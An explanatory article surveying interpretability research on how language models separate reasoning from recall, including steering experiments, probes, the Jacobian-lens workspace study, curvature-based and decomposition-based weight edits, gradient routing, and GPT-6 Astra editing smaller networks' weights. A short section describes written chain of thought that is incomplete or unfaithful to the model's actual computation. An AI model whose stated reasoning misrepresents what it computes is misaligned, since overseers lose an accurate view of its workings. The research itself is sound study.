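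A revision in July 2026 changed both the method and the conclusion. Venhoff and colleagues now give the base model a question without asking for step-by-step reasoning. They steer where the two models' predictions for the next token differ, and a small trained network sets the steering strength. They also added four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, trained from Qwen base models by reinforcement learning alone. For these, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap while steering 5% to 12% of tokens. For distilled models, they closed only 11%. For QwQ-32B, which Venhoff and colleagues describe as trained by a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning, the share of the gap closed on MATH500 fell from 91% to 14%. Because several parts of the method changed at once, it is hard to tell which change caused the fall.

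In one favorable example from the revised study, the hybrid solved a problem that the unsteered base model got wrong. The task was to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when |ax² + bx + c| is at most 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The hybrid first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, and started trying particular values. It reached the correct answer, 17, with a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1.

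### What the hybrid separates

The hybrid is evidence that carrying out a reasoning step is separate from choosing when to use it. The base model's weights carry out each step, and the thinking model's activations determine which type of step comes next. If the hybrid performs nearly as well as the thinking model, the base model must already have been able to do most of the steps, and training would have mainly changed when the model uses them.

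This argument holds only if the thinking model supplied just the timing, but it may have supplied more. In the original version, it also helped choose each steered token by ranking the candidates. In the revised version, the points of disagreement carry information about content. If a base model is about to write 54 instead of 53, the thinking model's disagreement marks exactly where the arithmetic is going wrong, which a schedule of step types would not reveal.

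The step types also account for only part of the headline figure. In the original QwQ experiment, the general vector alone raised accuracy from 63.4% to 76.8%, closing 58% of the gap. Choosing the step type at random gave 77.8%, and using random vectors gave 77.2%. Using the right vectors at the right times added about seven more points, a little under a third of the gap. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from making the base model write more like a thinking model generally.

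Another possibility is that the trained vectors supply some of the skill. Venhoff and colleagues argue that about 15 vectors can't hold enough information to produce answers to hundreds of different problems. That rules out stored answers, but a vector could still add a general tendency the base model lacked, such as rechecking a first result.

The low figure for distilled models also limits the claim. The original paper suggested that distillation, too, might mainly teach models when to use reasoning steps. If it did, the hybrids should have worked about as well for distilled models as for those trained by reinforcement learning. Imitating another model's text may teach new skills, or it may change the network in ways that a few vectors can't reproduce. The result for reinforcement learning is stronger, though it covers only one family of thinking models and mathematical problems.

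### Whether step types are distinct inside a model

The hybrid would be easier to interpret if each kind of step had a recognisable pattern in the activations that didn't depend on its wording. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, looked for such patterns in three thinking models with 7 to 31 billion weights. They used eight types of step, including decomposing a problem, recalling a formula, deduction and arithmetic, based on the mathematician George Pólya's account of problem solving. GPT-5 labelled the passages in 500 to 700 correct solutions per model and dataset. Its label matched the human annotators' majority label for 64 of 84 sampled passages.

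For each step type, the researchers trained a probe on some passages and tested it on others. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random passage of the right type than to a random passage of another type. Random guessing gives 0.5. Because "therefore" suggests a deduction and digits suggest arithmetic, they also trained classifiers on the words alone and on the passage's place in the solution.

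| What the classifier could use | Qwen3-8B | Gemma4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the solution | 0.718 | 0.751 |
| Words | 0.849 | 0.802 |
| Activations | 0.937 | 0.899 |

Words account for much, but not all, of the signal. The Qwen3-8B probe still scored 0.919 when Jeong and colleagues tested it only on passages containing vocabulary typical of a different step type. They also compared passages with similar wording but different step types against passages with different wording but the same type. The typical result favoured step type for all eight, but clearly for only five. Among passages dense with digits and symbols, the average was 0.917, with the smallest margin for arithmetic.

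The activations for the same word could also differ between types of step. They were mixed together in early layers but separated by step type towards the middle of the network. The word classifiers ignored word order, so a better text classifier might have narrowed the gap with the probes. It is harder to attribute the separation of identical words to weak classifiers, because the surrounding text must have changed how the model represented each word.

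To test where the signal comes from, the researchers blocked attention from the first token of a step to the 30 tokens before it. The pattern for that step became weaker, so it depends partly on the preceding reasoning. This doesn't show that the pattern causes the step, because the researchers measured the model's activations on a fixed text, where it couldn't write anything different. They didn't test whether adding the patterns would steer the model. They also say their labels describe the text, not hidden mental states.

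Qwen3-8B's probes recognised the type of a reasoning step almost as well when the step contained a factual error. In solutions with wrong final answers, they scored 0.955 on passages with a factual error and 0.971 on comparable passages without one, although deduction and arithmetic became somewhat harder to recognise when they went wrong. The model's representation of what kind of step it is taking is therefore partly independent of whether the step's content is right.

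### Steps that never reach the page

The reasoning steps a model writes are part of its output and may differ from the steps the network computes. For example, a model can write "carry the 1" but get the sum by another method. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that written reasoning is often incomplete, selective or unfaithful. It cites evidence that researchers can use activations to predict whether an answer will be correct before the model has finished writing the relevant reasoning. In some cases, they could stop the model early with little or no loss of accuracy.

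Networks can also carry out several steps without writing any of them. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a small transformer that solved symbolic problems by working backwards from the goal inside its layers. The network's depth limited how many steps it could take. Written steps get around such a limit because the model takes its earlier text as input when it computes the next token. The text can therefore affect the computation even when it doesn't describe that computation accurately.

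For the hybrid, "backtracking" and "checking" are names for kinds of sentence. Steering raised its scores on MATH500, so it did more than change the style of the text, but the higher scores don't show that the model ran an internal check wherever it wrote that it was checking. To study the computation directly, researchers would have to find steps in the activations, including ones the model doesn't write down.

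### A shared workspace

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for reasoning steps in Anthropic's Claude models. They compare their findings with *global workspace theory*, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain run separately but can read from a small shared store of information. The theory associates the shared store with conscious access and flexible reasoning, and the separate processes with automatic mental activity.

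Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, estimates which words an activation tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculated how a small change to the residual stream there would change the final residual stream at the same or later positions, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final, later position) / ∂h(layer, position).

Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the step that normally turns the final stream into word scores gives a ranked list of words. The method also gives each vocabulary word its own direction in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the combinations of a small number of these directions, typically up to 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

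Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 prompts with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the expected answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer itself, so the spider direction wasn't simply encoding the answer 8.

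The lens can also show the order of steps. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 answered 49 without writing out any steps. The value 21 reached the top of the lens's list about 70% of the way through the layers, 42 a little later, and 49 only at the end. Patching confirmed that the values mattered at these depths. These steps form a short procedure inside the network, found without relying on the model's description of them.

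A workspace should also make the same content available to different operations. The researchers swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. Across 16 such operations on countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best on countries and poorly on numbers. These swaps change the word and keep the operation, the reverse of what a function vector does. Together, the two methods suggest that operations are partly separate from the words they act on.

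### Flexible and automatic processing

To find out which tasks depend on this space, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage, replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations, and varied only the task. When asked to name the language, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. This pattern held across eight passages.

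Line lengths gave a similar result. When the model continued a passage with lines of about 46 characters, it broke its lines at roughly the right place, and no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties had no effect on the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for only the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

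The model therefore seems to have two routes to the same information, one for routine use and one for reporting it or using it in a new task. An auditor who edited the shared representation of the language would change the model's answers about the passage without changing the language it writes in. Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active word directions at each position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. The model could still write fluently and do much routine processing, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

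Some control information also passes through the space. In one experiment, the model chose between A and B, and had to repeat or switch its previous choice depending on whether the last outcome had made it "happy" or "sad". The lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch" before the answer, and swapping them reversed the choice. The experiment doesn't show how the network arrives at a strategy or which components carry it out.

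### Doubts about the workspace

The Jacobian lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it could miss longer phrases or unnamed ideas that belong to the workspace. This may be why swaps of numbers often failed, or the model may handle small numbers elsewhere. The method also starts by selecting directions that affect words, so it is unsurprising that those directions play a role in verbal reports. The evidence about hidden steps is more informative. The researchers found representations of these steps without using the lens, then split each one into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. When they prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space, swapping the outside part changed the answer in only 6% of trials.

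Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a response from Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they explain that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey while the paper was still changing, partly in response to their questions. In the paper, Gurnee and colleagues note that a transformer lacks several features of the theory, including the recurrent loops that broadcast information in the brain, and they take no position on subjective experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, likewise concludes that the results show neither the presence nor the absence of subjective experience.

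Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a task could count as automatic for a language model if it doesn't depend on the J-space. Under that definition, automatic tasks would bypass the J-space whatever the experiments found. The stronger evidence comes from tasks that people would have called routine before the experiments, such as continuing a passage in the same language, but those tests used only eight passages for language and eleven for line length.

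## Weights for recall and weights for reasoning

The J-space divides a model's activations, so edits to it are temporary. Dividing the weights in a similar way would allow permanent edits. If a model used some weights to recite memorised text and others to reason, an engineer could delete the weights used for reciting and keep those used for reasoning. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for such a division by measuring how much the model's errors depend on each part of its weights.

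### Loss curvature

A network's *loss* measures how wrong its predictions are, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Once training reaches a low point, moving the weights raises the loss again. *Curvature* is how sharply it rises. If the weights move a distance d in some direction, the loss rises by about ½ × curvature × d². A direction can be a single weight or a combination of weights that change together.

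Earlier research had linked memorised items to high curvature, because exact recall depends on precise settings of the weights. Merullo and colleagues instead averaged the curvature over many items, which reverses the pattern. An invented network with two weights shows why. Its output is

y = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂,

and its loss on an item is half the squared error. On 99 of 100 items, a₁ is 1 and a₂ is 0. On the last item, which the network has memorised, a₁ is 0 and a₂ is 4. The curvature along each weight is the square of its input. It is therefore 16 along w₂ for the memorised item, and only 1 along w₁ for each ordinary item.

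Suppose the network gets every item right and someone moves one weight by 0.5. Moving w₂ raises the loss on the memorised item by 2, whereas moving w₁ raises the loss on each ordinary item by 0.125. But the average curvature over all 100 items is 0.16 along w₂ and 0.99 along w₁, so the average loss is flatter along the memorised item's direction. A real model memorises many items, but each depends on a different combination of weights, so the average loss is nearly flat along each of those directions and stays curved along directions that many items share.

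### Ranking the directions and removing the flat ones

A complete table of curvatures has a row and a column for every weight, which is far too large to compute for a language model. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), a method from 2015, replaces it with two small tables for each weight matrix. Let a be the list of activations entering the matrix, and g the gradient at its output, meaning how much the loss would change with each output number. Then

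curvature ≈ G ⊗ A, where G = average of ggᵀ and A = average of aaᵀ.

A records which input patterns are common and strong, and G records which outputs the loss is sensitive to. The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of G multiplies every entry of A. Each table has principal directions, or eigenvectors, each with a strength. Pairing an input direction vⱼ of strength μⱼ with an output direction uᵢ of strength λᵢ gives one component of the weight matrix. That component reads from vⱼ and writes to uᵢ, and its estimated curvature is λᵢμⱼ. The two-weight network has only one output, so G is a single number. If that number is 1, K-FAC gives the same averages as before, 0.99 and 0.16.

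Merullo and colleagues computed these tables from about 20 million tokens of text. They then split each matrix W into its components, with sizes

Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ,

and kept the components with the highest curvature until they made up 60% of the total. They set the rest to zero and reassembled the matrix. In the two-weight network, w₁ accounts for 86% of the total curvature, so the edit would keep it and set w₂ to zero. The network would forget the memorised item and still get the other 99 right.

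### Less recitation

The main experiments used OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data. The researchers collected passages that the 7-billion-weight model could continue word for word for 48 tokens, then edited the MLPs in three of its 32 layers. On passages held back for testing, exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On well-known historical quotations, which played no part in tuning the edit, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A rival method, BalancedSubnet, uses a list of memorised passages to learn which weights to delete. It reduced recitation to 6.0% on passages like those in its list, but only to 60.0% on the quotations. The curvature edit needs no such list, although the researchers used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit.

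The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. A cruder edit, which drops the smallest components of each matrix without measuring curvature, was about as good at suppressing recitation in the 7-billion-weight model. In a version with 1 billion weights, the curvature-based edit had a clearer advantage on the quotations, with 27.7% still recited, compared with 39.6% after the cruder edit.

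The result was cleaner for an image classifier, because the researchers had chosen what it would have to memorise by giving 10% of its training images random labels. After the edit, the classifier repeated the random labels for 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and gave the true labels for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%. The classifier could evidently still apply the general rule after losing most of the memorised exceptions.

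### Arithmetic goes with the facts

Merullo and colleagues then tested the edited 7-billion-weight model on tasks that involve neither pure recitation nor pure reasoning:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Trivia questions with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
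| Counting objects | 62.4% | 39.6% |
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |
| Logical deduction, seven objects | 32.8% | 30.4% |

The trivia results seem to reflect a division between procedure and content. The model lost 13 points when it had to recall the fact but only four when it could read the answer in a text, so its ability to find and use information was largely intact. Logical deduction fits the same account, since each problem includes the facts needed to solve it.

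Arithmetic doesn't fit this division, because adding two numbers is a procedure, yet the edit damaged arithmetic more than trivia. One of the word problems gives Seattle 20 sheep, Charleston four times as many and Toulouse twice as many as Charleston. The edited model followed the same steps as the original, in the same order, and correctly got 80 and 160. It then wrote 20 + 80 + 160 = 220 instead of 260. The edit had spared the part of the computation that chooses the next step but damaged one of the operations used to carry out the steps.

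The edit also affected some facts much more than others. The model's knowledge of common relations, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while its accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78% of its original level. The ranking of facts by frequency is approximate, because it comes from an earlier OLMo model trained on different data. Since both kinds of fact are content, the edit seems to separate weights that many inputs share from weights that few inputs use. Common facts and logical deduction depend more on the shared weights, and rare facts and exact sums depend more on the specialised ones. We would expect exact sums to rely on specialised weights if the model adds with a collection of narrow heuristics, as Nikankin and colleagues argued. Merullo and colleagues do not conclude this, because a precise and well-organised method of addition could also use unusual directions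 in the weights.

The improvement on true/false expressions is weaker evidence for preserved reasoning than it appears. Merullo and colleagues print one problem that the edit fixed, "False or not (True) and False". The edited model grouped the terms wrongly and judged "False or not (True)" to be true, when it is false. A later step happened to cancel the mistake, so the final answer was right. One example can't explain a gain of almost five points, but it does show that a higher score on questions with two possible answers doesn't necessarily mean better logic.

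The edit may also hide memorised text without erasing it. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to remove it completely, and they expect that further training could bring it back.

### A direction for reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the division between recall and reasoning in activations. They took questions that need reasoning, such as "What is the answer of (5 + 2) * 3?", and questions that need memory, such as the capital of the USA. They averaged the activations at the last token for each kind of question, then subtracted the memory average from the reasoning average. They call the resulting direction a *linear reasoning feature*, or LiReF. To sort one large set of exam questions, they had GPT-4o score each from 0 (memory) to 1 (reasoning). They assigned other sets whole,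 counting GSM8K as reasoning. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, one direction separated the two kinds of question across school subjects and languages. In Llama 3 8B, a question's position along this direction correlated with GPT-4o's score at 0.84. Programming tasks fell near the middle, which looks more like a scale than the switch between two modes that Hong and colleagues describe.

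Steering along the direction improved accuracy by very different amounts. On the exam questions that GPT-4o had classed as reasoning, accuracy rose from 29.2% to 44.7% for Gemma 2 9B but only from 20.8% to 21.7% for Mistral 7B. On GSM8K the gains ranged from about one to four points. The researchers steered towards reasoning for reasoning questions and towards memory for memory questions, so the method requires classifying each question first. They also steered 184 questions that the model had got wrong and whose position along the direction contradicted GPT-4o's label, which corrected 21% of the answers. Because all 184 answers started out wrong, any disturbance that changed them could raise the score but not lower it.

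A more specific test used GSM-Symbolic, which takes GSM8K problems and changes their numbers and other details. Steering towards memory hurt accuracy on these variants more than on the original problems. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models had seen some GSM8K problems in training and partly remembered the answers.

LiReFs put school maths on the reasoning side, whereas the curvature edit groups it with recall, although both teams studied OLMo-2 7B. Both results can be right because the teams measured different things. Hong and colleagues recorded the model's state before it began to answer, when that state may already have encoded that the question needs working out. Merullo and colleagues measured which weights the model needed to finish the answer. In the sheep problem, the edited model still worked through the question step by step and failed only at the last sum.

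### Knowledge in lower layers, reasoning in higher ones

Yang, Gao and Wu, in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), separated the two by changing the prompt. They asked 15 models to answer multiple-choice questions either immediately ("fast") or after writing out their reasoning ("slow"). They treated fast accuracy as the contribution of knowledge and defined

reasoning gain = slow accuracy − fast accuracy.

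The average gain was 19.0 points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics, but −1.4 in history and −3.0 in political science. A negative gain means that writing out reasoning changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In the smallest Qwen model, for instance, reasoning corrected 30% of the wrong fast answers but changed 33% of the right ones to wrong.

These figures usefully measure when written reasoning helps, but fast accuracy doesn't measure only knowledge. Yang and colleagues would count a right answer as retrieved even if the model had worked it out inside its layers, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with a short sum.

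To locate the two abilities, they compared each layer's activations under the fast and slow prompts, using a similarity score called centered kernel alignment. In Qwen 7B and Llama 8B, the lower layers were similar under both prompts and the higher layers diverged. They conclude that knowledge retrieval happens mainly in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. A simpler explanation is that the last layers prepare the next word, and a model about to name an option has to produce a different word from one about to start an explanation. Those layers would therefore diverge even if reasoning took place throughout the network.

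The comparison also involved no intervention. The curvature edit is an intervention, and its results point the other way. Merullo and colleagues suppressed recitation and damaged recall of facts by editing layers 23 to 25 of 32, in the upper part of the network. Facts might still enter the computation in lower layers and depend on later ones to reach the output. But deleting weights only from the upper layers of OLMo-2, in order to remove reasoning and spare knowledge, would have had nearly the opposite effect.

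### Splitting the weights into small parts

Curvature ranks parts of a weight matrix without saying what any of them does. *Parameter decomposition* tries to split the weights into parts that each have one job. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the approach, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made it cheaper to run. It writes each matrix as a sum of *subcomponents*,

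W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …,

where each one reads from a single direction V and writes to a single direction U. The K-FAC components have this form too, but they come from a fixed formula. Here, a training process searches for subcomponents with three further properties. Each input should need as few of them as possible, the others should be removable in any combination without changing the output, and each should be computationally simple. A second network learns to predict which subcomponents an input needs.

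In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) made the removal test harsher by searching for the partial removals that do the most damage. This makes it harder for a decomposition to reproduce the network's outputs by a different route from the network's own. They split a language model with 67 million weights into about 10,000 subcomponents. One responded to the eyes of emoticons such as ":(". Goodfire, the company that led the work, reports in its *Paper Summary* that the researchers rewrote this subcomponent's output direction to favour the letter "o", and the model then completed emoticons as shocked faces. The side effects were fairly small, though somewhat larger than those of ordinary retraining.

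Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026, ICML workshop) decomposes only what a model uses on chosen inputs. The method trains on those inputs and on general text at the same time. It puts everything the model doesn't use on the chosen inputs into one large remainder, which the paper doesn't try to explain.

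### A model that knows only CSS

Vigouroux and Sharkey applied this to the same 67-million-weight model, choosing CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, as the input. They found 1,638 subcomponents, using about 7% of the computation the full decomposition had taken. When they ran the model with only those subcomponents, its predictions on CSS stayed fairly close to the original's, with a KL divergence of about 0.6 (0 would mean identical). The divergence was at least 2 on every other language they tested. The CSS-only model tended to repeat "the" when given English and "count" when given Python.

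Removing CSS and keeping everything else was harder, because the model also uses many of the 1,638 subcomponents outside CSS. The researchers looked for ones that were active often on CSS and rarely on general text. One responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Deleting such subcomponents one at a time worsened predictions for CSS and left predictions for other languages unchanged. This approach divides the model by subject, so the CSS-only model contains both procedure (the grammar of CSS) and content (its vocabulary).

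A smaller experiment comes closer to separating recall from reasoning. Python programmers usually write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", and the model completes both lines correctly. Decomposing it on just these two prompts gave 77 subcomponents. Of these, 18 matched ones found for numpy alone, 19 matched ones found for pandas alone, and 32 appeared in both. The 32 might be a procedure for completing an import line, and the rest might store the abbreviations, although some shared subcomponents may do something more general, such as recognising the start of a line.

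Vigouroux and Sharkey edited subcomponents of a larger model, with 85 million weights outside its word tables, which completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". When they deleted the subcomponents specific to one prompt, the model lost that completion, with almost no effect on other text. They also swapped the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents, so that the ones that recognised numpy produced the output for pandas, and vice versa. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", but still predicted "np" and "pd" normally in unrelated contexts. This is good evidence that the subcomponents are real, because the training process had only tested removing them, not rewiring them.

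These are short memorised phrases, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect knowledge about the world to be harder to edit. The method can also miss backup mechanisms. If two parts of a network do the same job, one is enough to reproduce the output, and the other can be left in the unexplained remainder. Vigouroux and Sharkey found preliminary signs of this in the CSS decomposition. The model might therefore still be able to do the task after an engineer deleted every part the method identified.

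### Choosing the regions during training

Engineers can train a network to have separate parts instead of looking for them once it is finished. In weight-sparse transformers, limiting the connections creates these parts, but training determines what each one does. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) assign particular abilities to particular regions of the network.

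Training works backwards from the loss to calculate how each weight should change. Gradient routing blocks part of that calculation, depending on the example. In the simplest version, it replaces an activation a with

m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a),

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The network's output is the same whether m is 1 or 0. If m is 0, though, the example can't change the earlier weights through that activation. An engineer who sets m to 0 everywhere outside a chosen region forces the network to learn from that example inside the region.

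In one test, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into a list of 32 numbers. Cloud and colleagues routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first half of the list and 5 to 9 to the second. A decoder trained on the second half alone could redraw 5 to 9, but drew nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

They also routed the word "California" to a single entry of a language model's residual stream. Related words that they hadn't routed, including "Oregon" and "Sacramento", became associated with that entry too. They call this *absorption*. It matters because nobody can label every example of a dangerous subject. If a region also attracts related material that wasn't labelled, deleting the region may remove more than the model learned from the labelled examples. In a small model trained on children's stories, they routed words from stories about forests and trees to extra neurons,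 then deleted those neurons. When only some of the forest stories had labels, this removed the model's ability on forest stories better than leaving the labelled stories out of training.

Later work tries to separate the removable weights from the rest more cleanly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) blocks changes to the weights directly, because blocking gradients at activations disturbs learning elsewhere and still lets some of the unwanted material through. It also switches off the removable weights during training on ordinary text, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative MLPs, or *experts*, and use only a few for each token. It trains hazardous knowledge into designated experts that developers can remove, and keeps attention and the other shared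 weights fixed.

In all these examples the labels mark a subject, so each region receives whatever the network learns from that subject, whether facts or skills. To isolate a procedure, an engineer would need labels for what the network does. Cloud and colleagues tried something like this with an agent that can move to either of two kinds of square on a grid, "diamond" or "ghost". They routed the two behaviours to different modules, labelling as little as 1% of the training data. Deleting the ghost module steered the agent towards diamonds. The maze-solving mouse also had two destinations, but ordinary training had spread its attraction to cheese over at least 11 channels, so there was no single module to delete.

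## Language models that read and edit another network's weights

Human researchers planned all the edits described so far. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT report eight experiments in which a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, read, repaired or wrote the weights of much smaller networks. In what they call *weight-space programming*, the language model works from a goal stated in ordinary language and sets the weights itself, without using gradient descent, the usual training method.

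Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute then spent three days repeating and extending some of the experiments. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), they confirmed the main results they tested but found the abilities narrower than the original post suggested.

### Stopping a model from looping

Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with about 800 million weights, can write out its reasoning before it answers, but it often never reaches an answer. Recordings in TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground* show the model writing "wait, let me verify" and repeating the same check until it runs out of space. The fault is in the control structure, which keeps selecting this useful step instead of moving on. Takehi and colleagues tested the model on MATH-500, the competition problems that Venhoff and colleagues had used for their hybrid models. It reached the 32,768-token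 limit on 93% of its answers and scored 7.9%.

Astra was asked to make Qwen better at mathematics, and could use Python and run Qwen up to 50 times on practice problems. According to Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, the prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem but not how to fix it. Astra confirmed that Qwen was looping, then wrote short pairs of texts, one with repetition and one without. It used the pairs to find a direction d in the activations that was associated with looping, and traced that direction to the MLPs in layers 15 and 19.

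Each neuron j in an MLP has an activation zⱼ and writes to the residual stream through its own list of 1,024 weights, wⱼ. The MLP's output is the sum of zⱼwⱼ over all its neurons. Astra picked 64 neurons in each of the two layers and subtracted a multiple cⱼ of d from each neuron's list, so that

new output = old output − (sum of cⱼzⱼ) × d.

The edit changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. Wang and colleagues point out that it is a form of steering whose strength depends on how active the chosen neurons are.

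After the edit, only 33.1% of the answers reached the limit, and accuracy on MATH-500 was 48.1%. Scores also rose from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 21.0% to 62.3% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. On MATH-500, the share of answers that finished rose by 60 points and the share that were correct rose by 40, so the extra finished answers could account for the whole gain. Qwen could already solve many of these problems, and the edit let it reach the answer. The gain on IFEval fits this explanation, since a loop can ruin an answer on any subject. But the edit could also have caused a small loss of skill that the larger gain from fewer loops would hide.

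Takehi and colleagues checked their explanation on Gemma 3 270M, a smaller model that rarely loops. Astra raised Gemma's MATH-500 score from 6.8% to 7.7% at best, or four or five more problems out of 500. The Russian news report *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) attributes the failure to Gemma's mistakes, which are ordinary errors in arithmetic and algebra with no single local cause. If a model does addition with many narrow heuristics, as Nikankin and colleagues proposed, or has never learned the algebra, an editor has no single direction to subtract.

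### How the gain depends on the settings

The *temperature* setting controls how often a language model picks an unlikely next token. Takehi and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which favours the most likely tokens. Once a passage has appeared several times, the most likely continuation is often the same passage again, so a low temperature tends to keep the model repeating it.

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication that used Claude, reports that the unedited Qwen loops less at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves less for a loop-removing edit to fix. At that setting, 39% of Qwen's answers to four easy problems still reached the full limit. With written reasoning switched off, none of 256 answers reached the limit, even at a temperature of 0.6. Goworek and colleagues also cite a review by Curtis Pyke, which reports that the gain from Astra's edit shrinks sharply under other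 sampling settings.

The score also depends on the length limit. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) reproduced Astra's edit, and the edited model scored 52.1% with a limit of 32,768 tokens but only 6.7% with a limit of about 4,000. The edited model eventually stops, but it often generates many tokens first.

As an alternative, Syed used gradient descent to train a small number of weights (at most 139,750) on Qwen's own correct answers. This took two to nine minutes on one GPU. The Russian outlet Инк reported that Astra's session took about 20 hours. The trained edit scored 39.5% with the short limit, far above Astra's edit, and about 45.6% with the long limit, somewhat below Astra's. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength version of the trained one gave 62.2%, so the two edits probably fix partly different problems.

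Syed's edit mostly changed weights attached to channels in the first three layers whose values are nearly the same for every input. Changing these weights has almost the same effect as adding a constant. Syed found that adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model worked as well as an edit confined to those channels. Since three vectors can't store the answers, this is strong evidence that Qwen's failure to stop is largely separate from its knowledge of mathematics.

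Similar edits don't work on every model that loops. In *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026), an edit to a pruned model removed the directions that four attention heads wrote most strongly during loops. On new problems, the edited model scored 4.8 points lower than the unedited one, a difference that could be due to chance. Penalising repeated tokens during sampling was more promising, raising the number of practice problems solved from 71 to 86.

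Luck may also have contributed to Astra's result. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes that Takehi and colleagues ran Astra only once for each limit on trial runs, and that more trial runs didn't always help. With 25 trial runs instead of 50, Qwen reached just 14.1% on MATH-500. Its IFEval score was 39.9%, lower than the 49.0% Astra achieved with 10 trial runs.

### Decompiling a network that Astra wrote

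Takehi and colleagues also asked Astra to write game-playing networks from scratch. It received a description of the game and its source code, and had to give a complete set of weights in a single reply, without running any code. In Breakout, a player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. Astra's network scored 517 on a miniature version of the game. A network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of training with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, though Goworek and colleagues suspect that the training was poorly tuned.

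In the replication, Astra's three Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. To test whether Astra was reproducing a network from its training data, Goworek and colleagues made one version of Breakout with left and right swapped and another with the board upside down. The network for standard Breakout scored almost nothing on either version, but the networks Astra wrote for them averaged 515, so Astra was evidently working from the code it had been given.

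Goworek and colleagues then tried to recover the procedure from the weights. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and, separately, Astra itself the Breakout network Astra had made, along with the game's rules and source code. Both models could analyse the weights in Python but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Each produced a Python program within about six minutes. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested and matched its average score over 1,000 games.

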